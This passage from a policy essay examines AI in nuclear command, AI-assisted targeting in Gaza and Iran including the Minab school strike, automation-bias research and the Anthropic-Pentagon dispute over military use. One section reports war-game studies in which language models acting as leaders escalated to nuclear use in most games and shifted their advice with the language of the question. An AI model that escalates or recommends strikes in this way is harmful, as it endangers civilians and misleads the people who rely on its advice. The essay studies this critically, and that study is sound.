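| Launch | Crews check that the order is genuine and fire the missiles | Check the order and fire | Unclear, because the president has already decided |

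Computers have helped with the early steps for decades, and the armed forces want AI to do more of this work. General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command in charge of American nuclear forces, argued in 2024 that AI would help leaders decide faster and better but must never decide for them. His position is probably close to the consensus among nuclear-armed states, and it does not rule out using AI for the steps in the first four rows of the table.

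### What governments have promised

The older promises were broader than the recent ones. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That year's American *Nuclear Posture Review*, quoted in AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act*, promised a human "in the loop" for the same actions. "Informing" covers warning, assessment and advice. But even the broader promise may require little, because an officer who forwards an AI system's assessment without examining it is still in the loop.

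In February 2023 the State Department included similar wording in a declaration on military AI, but dropped it from the version that other countries endorsed that November.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first such statement by the leaders of both countries, and Russia did not join it. The statement is a political commitment without definitions, inspections or penalties, and it does not mention the use of AI to inform the decision.

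Congress put a related commitment into law a month later. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 declares it American policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards. These include checking that orders really come from the command authorities, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions. The section therefore covers the last row of the table, where crews fire the missiles, which the Biden-Xi statement arguably does not. But it states a policy without explicitly prohibiting anything, and it does not cover AI that advises the president.

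In 2025 the General Assembly went further with a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It called on nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control and oversight, and to publish policies stating that AI in the systems will not, on its own, start a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the United States and Russia voted against. The United States had complained that a broader resolution on military AI that year led towards global governance, and the same complaint applies to a request to publish nuclear doctrine. It is also harder to keep a promise about a whole command system than about a single order, and governments keep the details of these systems secret.

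Such resolutions do not bind anyone. 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026, 75 countries that are committed to abolishing nuclear weapons urged all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. This appeal is not binding either, and none of the 75 countries has nuclear weapons.

### The Senate committee's clause

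Members of Congress first tried to write the American promise into law in 2023. Senator Ed Markey's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* would have barred federal spending on using autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control to launch nuclear weapons. The ban also covered selecting targets for a nuclear launch, according to Congress Docket's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023). The House version had twenty Democratic and five Republican co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Ken Buck, a Republican sponsor, called AI launches without a human chain of command "reckless, dangerous" in a statement that Common Dreams (2023) published. The Senate bill never left committee and died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

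The Senate Armed Services Committee revived the idea in its draft of the 2027 defence act. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft forbids using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Coons-Reed bill, which the committee largely followed, mentioned only launch. Adding "detonation" makes it clearer that the ban covers a bomb dropped from an aircraft.

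This rule is much firmer than most of those the committee wrote for other weapons. It has no "to the maximum extent practicable" qualifier, and nobody has to decide what level of human judgment is appropriate. It covers autonomy as well as AI, so the department could not avoid the rule by using software too simple to count as AI.

Some gaps remain. The Coons-Reed bill's prohibition applies to the secretary of defense, but the president makes the launch decision. If a president asked a chatbot whether to retaliate and followed its recommendation, the secretary would arguably not have broken the law. The bill also allows exceptions in "another statute", but this matters less, since Congress can always change its own laws. The largest gap is the word "decision", because a machine can do all the work leading up to a decision without formally making it.

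It is unconfirmed whether the nuclear AI clause survived negotiations. The House text of 8 December 2026 has no such clause in its titles on procurement and research, but the Senate committee had placed its AI rules much later, in sections 1647 and 1653 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), so the absence doesn't show that negotiators dropped it.

A ban on machine decisions also leaves open which humans should decide. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office argues that the launch decision should remain "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". That protects the president's control but gives the public no more say than before. Markey and Ted Lieu, who sponsored the 2023 ban in the Senate and the House, have also proposed for years that a president should need a declaration of war from Congress before using nuclear weapons first. Their bill would do more for collective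 self-determination than the AI clause, but it has attracted much less Republican support. Congress usually has no time to vote when missiles are already on their way, but it could vote before a first strike, because the president chooses when that happens.

### Targets and advice

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced a bill on 2 June 2026 that would have banned the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons. The committee left this ban out. Like the 2023 bill, the ban was meant to control a step before the launch order. The armed forces would understandably resist this, because planners prepare lists of nuclear targets years in advance and revise them constantly, and AI can search satellite images far faster than they can. An analyst who uses AI to notice that a missile base has closed might remove it from the list, which seems harmless or even good.

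Using AI to find mobile missiles is more troubling. Russia and China move some of their nuclear missiles around on trucks so that an enemy cannot destroy them all in a surprise attack. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, warned in 2018 that AI might make such forces easier to track. A government that expects to lose its missiles in the first hour of a war has a reason to fire them early, or to let officers or machines fire them without waiting for orders. So AI that only selects targets could make war more likely even if a human makes every decision.

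A complete ban on AI in targeting would stop both uses, but it would be hard to enforce because conventional targeting uses the same images and software. The House committee's broader text covers mission planning as well as target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If the final policy covered AI-generated nuclear plans, it would subject them to some review without banning analysts from using AI.

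AI advice during an attack is harder to regulate than target lists because there is so little time. Suppose a system reports a 97 per cent probability that 200 missiles are approaching, and the president has six minutes to decide. He cannot examine how the system reached its estimate, though he can still refuse to act on it. Automation bias will probably be at its worst when he is frightened and his advisers are relying on the same report.

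The best existing protection against false alarms is to compare independent kinds of evidence. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the American warning computers, which showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and called off the alert. An AI system that combined satellite and radar data into one estimate could weaken this protection, because a single software error might affect both. Representative Beyer's bill would require a second source for targets of autonomous weapons. A similar rule for nuclear warning would give commanders at least one stream of evidence that hasn't passed through the AI system. Checking that evidence would take some time, but without the rule only the president's formal choice is protected.

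### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. His computers reported an American missile launch, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Relations were unusually tense, as Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board less than four weeks earlier. Petrov reported a malfunction because he reasoned that the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and radar operators saw nothing. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the false alarm.

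Petrov did not have the launch decision to make, though people often cite him as proof that humans must make it. His job, which belongs in the second row of the table, was to judge the warning and pass it to his superiors, who might well have waited for radar confirmation anyway. His case supports, at most, a rule about warning. A government could replace him with software and still comply with the Biden-Xi statement and the Senate committee's clause.

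It is less clear that software would have done worse. Modern AI might recognise reflected sunlight better than the satellite system did, and Petrov's reasoning that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles is in so many books that a language model would probably raise it. Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. His story is also famous because he guessed correctly. If an officer had dismissed a real attack for equally sensible reasons, people would have cited the case as an argument for automation.

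Petrov added a judgment that did not depend entirely on the satellites. He knew something about American strategy, the radars and the satellite system's hurried introduction, and he was free to reject the computer's report. A law could protect these conditions by requiring the military to give warning officers other evidence, tell them about the system's past errors and not punish them for doubting it. Petrov's superiors did not reward him, and he later recalled being reprimanded for failing to keep his log during the alarm.

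### Perimeter and the case for automation

The Soviet Union also built a system for the opposite danger, in which a real attack killed its leaders before they could respond. Perimeter entered service in the mid-1980s. The journalist David Hoffman, in *The Dead Hand* (2009), describes roughly how it worked:

1. In a crisis, the leadership could switch the system on, which gave permission to fire in advance.
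2. Sensors then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation.
3. If they found them, the system checked whether it could still reach the high command.
4. If it could not, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers could launch special rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles.

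Soviet designers considered a version without the officers, but Hoffman's sources told him that they rejected it. The version they built would satisfy most of the promises above, since leaders activate it and humans fire the rockets. Yet the officers might know little about the attack beyond the sensor readings. They would be like a cabinet that has learned everything about a convoy from one system, but with even less chance to ask anyone else. The fully automatic version would breach the Senate committee's clause if the United States built it. A law that covered only "artificial intelligence" might not apply to it, because it could be built with a few seismic sensors and a timer.

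The argument for such a system starts from deterrence. An enemy will not attack if it is sure of retaliation, so a country must convince it that killing the leaders will not prevent it. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in 2019 that the United States needed a "dead hand" of its own, because faster and stealthier missiles could leave the president too little time to respond. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that automating retaliation protects human judgment earlier in the process, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die can wait when a warning looks doubtful.

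Yarynich's argument seems to me the stronger of these, but submarines provide most of the same benefit.

Missile submarines can stay hidden for months, so a country that has them does not need to answer an attack within minutes. Each new British prime minister writes letters to the submarines' commanders, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. This means a human decides in advance how to respond, and another human judges whether the time has come to carry out that decision.

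An automatic system could also fire by mistake. If the chance of this were one in a thousand each year, it would be about 5 per cent over fifty years. If all nine nuclear-armed states had such a system, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in that time would be about 36 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but nobody could show by testing that the real risk was much lower, since there has never been a nuclear exchange to test against. The gain in deterrence is also uncertain, because an automatic threat deters only an enemy that knows about it, and the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret.

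### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, studied how language models behave as national leaders. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in 21 games, with more than 300 turns overall. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action. The action did not have to match the signal, and could be anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

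In about 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller type meant for the battlefield. Strategic nuclear attacks also occurred, but rarely. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply, and conflicts sped up when both sides found each other's threats credible, which is a problem for the deterrence argument. No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, though some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

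The 95 per cent figure does not estimate how often AI would start a nuclear war, because the models played only each other, in invented crises, and may have treated the exercise as a game to win. People also take risks in war games that they would not take in office, so without humans playing the same games, it is hard to tell how much of the escalation came from the models rather than the design. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts, using a scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) recounts their findings that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that changes in the scenario strongly affected the models' answers.

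That later study, whose title ends with "Try Asking It in Japanese", points out that Payne ran all his simulations in English, and it examines whether other languages can strengthen a model's restraint. If a recommendation to use nuclear weapons depends on the language of the question, the system fails the tracking condition, because the reasons for and against a strike are the same in every language. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the tests to proliferation and arms control. These added tests are useful because a model that escalates in a crisis might still give good advice on avoiding one.

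No government has proposed letting a chatbot order a launch, so these experiments matter mainly for the use of AI in advising leaders. A staff officer might ask a model to draft options for the president, and if it behaved like the models in Payne's games, none of the options would involve backing down. The president would still make the decision, but without seeing an option he might have preferred. The Senate committee's clause would permit this. A rule requiring human advisers to present at least one option without nuclear use, and to explain the case for it, would address the problem without banning the software.

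## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

The Geneva draft and most of the American bills apply to weapons that choose their own targets. In Gaza and Iran, software has more often helped draw up lists of people and buildings to attack, and officers have then approved the strikes. Defenders of these systems cite the approval as proof that humans still decide, but it is fairly weak proof if the officers had only seconds for each target and saw only what the software showed them.

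### From data to a target list

Procedures differ between armies. For targets that it plans in advance, the American military works roughly like this:

1. Satellites, drones, radars, intercepted calls and informants supply data.
2. Software detects objects in the images, or links phones and addresses to people, and compares the results with existing databases.
3. The software ranks the candidates, and analysts put some of them forward as targets.
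4. Other analysts "vet" each target by checking that the intelligence about it is accurate.
5. Commanders and lawyers "validate" it by checking that an attack would be lawful and would serve the campaign. Staff estimate how many civilians it might kill.
6. A commander approves the strike and a crew carries it out.
7. Analysts study what the weapon actually hit.

Analysts, lawyers and commanders can each reject a bad target before the strike. But a lawyer usually works from the file that the analysts give her and has nothing to compare it with. If the file describes a school as a barracks, she may approve a strike that kills children even though her legal reasoning is sound.

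Software saves the most time at the second and third steps, so more targets reach the analysts who vet them. Unless the army also adds analysts, each target gets less attention.

### Lavender

The best-known account of such a system is *‘Lavender’*, an article by Abraham (2024) for the magazine +972, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said a system called Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, according to how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and the list held as many as 37,000 names at one point (Fortune, 2024). The data behind the scores also included some civil defence workers, so the system may have learned to mistake rescue workers for fighters.

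According to The Conversation, another system, Habsora, proposed buildings to bomb, and one called Where's Daddy? alerted the army when a man on Lavender's list came home, often to his family.

The officers estimated Lavender's accuracy at about 90 per cent, after colleagues checked a sample of its names by hand. Early in the war, the army let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the system had chosen someone. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one source reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

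That check would catch very few mistakes. It could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male rescue worker or a man who had been given a militant's old phone. If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would contain 3,700 mistakes, and nearly all of them could pass. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could get through the whole list in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks. These figures are only illustrations, because the list was not a count of strikes and the army may have checked some targets much more carefully.

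Even if the army identifies a militant correctly, a strike on him may kill a disproportionate number of civilians. Abraham's sources said that the army was willing to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians to reach one junior militant. Checking the target's sex does not show whether those deaths would be proportionate.

The Israeli military says that the computer's output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). In a statement to the *Guardian*, it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, denied using AI to identify militants, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny Lavender's existence.

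Fortune could not verify the officers' claims. Their accounts are hard to dismiss because they agree with one another and come from people who did the work, but six unnamed people cannot establish how a whole army behaved. The officers and the army agree that a human approved the strikes, but disagree about what that person did before approving them. Records of how long officers spent on each file would settle much of this disagreement, but only the army has them.

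### The first day of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. With its help, the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) adds that Maven supported almost all American strikes.

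A single team reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each, and twenty teams working in parallel would have about 29 minutes for each. The number of reviewers is not public, and staff had surely prepared many of the targets before the war. But a busy analyst may see no reason to reopen a file that passed its checks years ago.

In a hypothetical case where 100 of the 1,000 targets are wrong and reviewers catch 30 per cent of the errors, 70 wrong targets remain. A second review with the same success rate would reduce them to 49, but only if the second team examined new information. If it read the same files, it might well miss the same 70.

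Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, and that mistakes will follow. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Maven used to be rather poor at recognising objects. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 showed that it identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its rate fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions. Image recognition has improved a great deal since, and the worst known American error of the war does not seem to have come from a misread image.

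### Why American missiles hit a school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Iranian state media had reported 168 deaths, and other officials more than 175. The second missile struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first strike, according to a United Nations report described in YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026).

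The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the school building was the missiles' intended point of impact, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and an American military database still listed it as part of the compound.

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises what officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review later told Bloomberg, though its headline goes further than the evidence. New walls and entrances had apparently separated the school from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that did not feed into the main database. The Pentagon had also cut its staff for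 preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, leaving one such specialist at the command responsible for Iran. None of these specialists reviewed the site before the strike.

| Claim about the cause | Main evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | The preliminary military inquiry, the UN mission, and video of a Tomahawk | Very firm, although the administration has not directly accepted blame |
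| The target file was years out of date | Officials familiar with two stages of the military's inquiry, and satellite images | Firm |
| Officers ignored warnings to recheck old intelligence | Three unnamed sources who spoke to CNN | Plausible, but no document is public |
| Staff relied too heavily on AI | Officials who described the unreleased review to Bloomberg | Plausible, but Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
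| An AI system picked out the school by itself | Only the fact that Maven was in use that day | Unsupported by any published finding |

The accounts differ on whether software warned officers about the old intelligence. CNN's sources said that officers bypassed alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said that some staff expected Maven to flag the stale file and that it did not. Both could be true if the alerts were in a different program, or if they were so general that officers had learned to click past them. Officers would be more to blame if they ignored a warning than if they never received one.

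Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error. A close precedent without modern AI is the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people. It happened because the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had put a Yugoslav arms agency at the wrong address and the databases meant to catch such mistakes did not show the embassy's new location.

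So a mistake like the one in Minab could have happened without AI. AI may still have made this one more likely, because Maven cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, leaving less time for someone to check the targets again. The school had a public website and years of online activity, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. An analyst assigned to check could probably have found the website within 29 minutes using a web browser.

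Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, the company added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The new feature suggests that an automatic check was feasible, though it does not show that the software was defective in February.

Maven also reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's language model. The *New York Times* reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). If Amodei does not know, outsiders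 have little chance of finding out without the Pentagon's records.

### Experiments on people who check machines

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people use AI advice in a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They gave an answer, saw advice that supposedly came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the result is more useful for deciding whom to train than for estimating how often real officers make mistakes.

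Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 80 to 20 per cent. The assumption that reviewers catch 30 per cent of errors is therefore not especially pessimistic.

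Training in AI does not remove the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 doctors who had each taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, while the others scored 85 per cent.

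Reviewers are also less likely to reject an AI system's suggestion when doing so takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age or education did. An army that makes analysts write a memo to reject a target, but lets them approve one with a click, will probably get more approvals than it intends.

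There is also good evidence that oversight can work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where staff used a risk score to decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had given some families the wrong score, and although the staff did not know this, they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. They had spoken to the callers and could look up the families' records, so they could notice when a score made no sense. A targeting officer who sees only a name, a score and a map cannot check the score in this way.

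*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. Human review is therefore a doubtful permanent safeguard, because people will add less as the software improves, except where they have information that the software lacks.

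Some changes to the procedure help. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on bad advice when they had to think first, for instance by giving their own answer before seeing the software's recommendation, though participants liked the most effective designs least. Regular practice without the machine may also help. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that doctors at four Polish clinics detected precancerous growths in 28 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, but in 22 per cent of those done without it afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may explain part of the fall, but it is some of the first real evidence for Schwarz's worry that skills decay.

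None of these experiments involved officers choosing targets in a war. Armies could test their own reviewers by slipping files with known errors into exercises, much as airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray queue to see whether screeners notice them. If reviewers caught only three in ten, commanders would know before a missed error killed someone in a war.

### Oversight rules as cover

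Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that requirements for human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies expect of them. He also argued that by assuming people can, the policies give governments an excuse to adopt flawed systems that might otherwise face more resistance. Officials can promise that a human will catch the errors, and the human gets the blame when errors get through.

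The Israeli military and Amodei both responded to questions about AI in Gaza and Iran by saying that a human makes the decision. Neither said how often that human rejects the AI's proposals, and both statements would be true even if officers approved 999 of every 1,000.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before using it. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. This is harder for armies, since publishing a system's error rate gives the enemy information. But a legislative committee could review the figures in closed session, so it would know about a low catch rate, such as 30 per cent, before deciding whether to approve the system.

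Humans also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, and investigators blamed overwhelmed sailors. The ship's computers had recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew believed it was diving towards them. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which copies existing procedures can speed this up. He thinks "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. He added that militaries could buy software that looks for schools, but they rarely ask for it.

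Lewis is surely right about learning from mistakes, but checking afterwards comes too late for the first victims. On 28 February, more than a thousand strikes took place before anyone could have learned much from them. Applying Green's test before the war might have revealed that nobody was responsible for rechecking old files.

### Who answers for a wrongful strike

The analyst who last handled the file is the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist M. C. Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a technical failure and protects the system's reputation, even though the operator may have had little control over the system. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors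 found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, because she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had given her the dull task of watching a car that nearly always drove itself.

Military rank makes this worse. Filler warns that senior leaders can plead that they lacked knowledge or control, which pushes accountability down the hierarchy. A fair inquiry would ask whether the analyst had the time and information to find the mistake, and whether she could have rejected the target without damaging her career. If so, she should answer for approving it, but if she had 20 seconds to decide and a quota to meet, the officer who set those terms is more accountable.

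International criminal law can hold that officer responsible, but not easily. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is guilty if subordinates committed crimes, the commander knew or should have known, and the commander failed to prevent or punish them. An analyst who sincerely believed that a school was a barracks did not intend to attack civilians, and an honest mistake is usually not a war crime. So a commander can run a process that predictably produces such mistakes and not be guilty under the doctrine, because no subordinate committed a crime.

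He might still be guilty of his own conduct if he ordered strikes knowing that the files were unreliable, since some tribunals have accepted recklessness as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians. The UN mission seems to have reasoned similarly. According to Crust News, it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, and that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The finding is not legally binding, and the State Department gives it no credibility. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, has said the school stood on an active cruise missile base, but this matters less because the missiles were not aimed at the base.

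CNN's report of ignored warnings therefore matters legally, because a warning an officer dismissed is evidence of what he knew. But the knowledge requirement also gives officers a reason to avoid seeing alerts, since an officer who never sees one is safer from prosecution than one who does. The record-keeping duties in the American bills would help if they covered who saw each alert and who overrode it.

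Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, so the American military itself would probably have to hold any trial. According to KEYT, lawmakers have said that the military's own investigator submitted a first version of his report on the strike in April and that Central Command held on to it. In a July letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators demanded the full report and an unclassified version within a week. By October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). It had still not released any findings by 26 November, after voters had chosen a new Congress.

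The Pentagon responded better after an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 and killed 42 people. The military published a redacted report within seven months and disciplined 16 of its members, although it charged none of them with a crime.

State responsibility does not depend on anyone's state of mind, so a victim's lawyer would need to show a breach of the laws of war but not a guilty individual. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, a country that breaks those laws must pay compensation where the case demands it, and is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. Human Rights Watch argued within two weeks of the Minab strike that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which would be a breach. Finding a court to hear the claim is difficult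 because American courts rarely hear claims about combat abroad, foreign courts generally grant other states immunity for what their armies do, and the International Court of Justice needs the consent of both governments.

### Paying without proof of a crime

Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, wants states to pay for wartime harm even if nobody can prove a crime. Her article *War Torts* (2016) proposes making states strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons. A second *War Torts* article (2022) extends the idea to civilian harm from war in general, including harm from lawful attacks. Under this broader rule, the families in Minab would only have to show that an American missile killed their children. They have almost no way to find out what Maven displayed or which officer dismissed an alert, and they would not need to.

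Her proposal also gives armies a reason to prevent mistakes. Under existing law, a state owes nothing for civilians it kills lawfully, so it gains little financially from being more careful than the law requires. If it had to pay for each death, employing staff to prevent civilian harm would start to save it money.

The strength of this incentive would depend on the price. At 500,000 dollars for each of the 156 people killed in Minab, a figure chosen for illustration, the United States would owe 78 million dollars, or less than a hundredth of one per cent of the 1.15 trillion dollar defence bill that the House passed in July. The money would matter a great deal to the families, but it would have little effect on the Pentagon unless it came out of the budget of the command that fired the missiles. Critics also worry that a price list would make killing civilians look like a purchase, and that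 rich states could more easily afford it. The states that do most of the bombing would also have to agree to the scheme, and they have no obvious reason to do so.

States have sometimes paid voluntarily. The United States gave $4.5 million to the injured and the families of those killed in the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. It also gave $61.8 million to the families of those on the Iranian airliner, eight years after the *Vincennes* shot it down, without admitting liability. No fixed rule governed these payments, and China's power to insist presumably helped the victims in Belgrade.

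A government could compensate the families without explaining why their children died, and might even pay quickly to avoid explaining. A compensation scheme could guard against this by requiring the state to publish the cause of each strike it pays compensation for. After the US bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the CIA publicly explained how its officers had got the address wrong, dismissed one of them and reprimanded six others.

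## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use

The company that supplies a model can also limit its military use through conditions in its contract. Anthropic set such conditions for its language model, Claude. In early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop them. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to exclude it from federal work. The lawsuits that followed were about procurement law and free speech, but the underlying disagreement was over who decides how an army may use a commercial model.

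### The two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest public account of the dispute that followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

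In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons on the grounds that current models are too unreliable, and to mass domestic surveillance on the grounds that it violates fundamental rights. Better models would remove the first objection but strengthen the second. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had offered to help with research on reliability, according to *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*.

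Amodei also told the Pentagon that AI allows surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". American agencies can buy phone location data from commercial brokers, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did so without warrants. Tracking millions of people with this data used to take more analysts than any agency had, but AI makes it practical. An agency that promises to stay within the law can therefore do much more surveillance than it could when Congress wrote the law.

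### From ultimatum to blacklist

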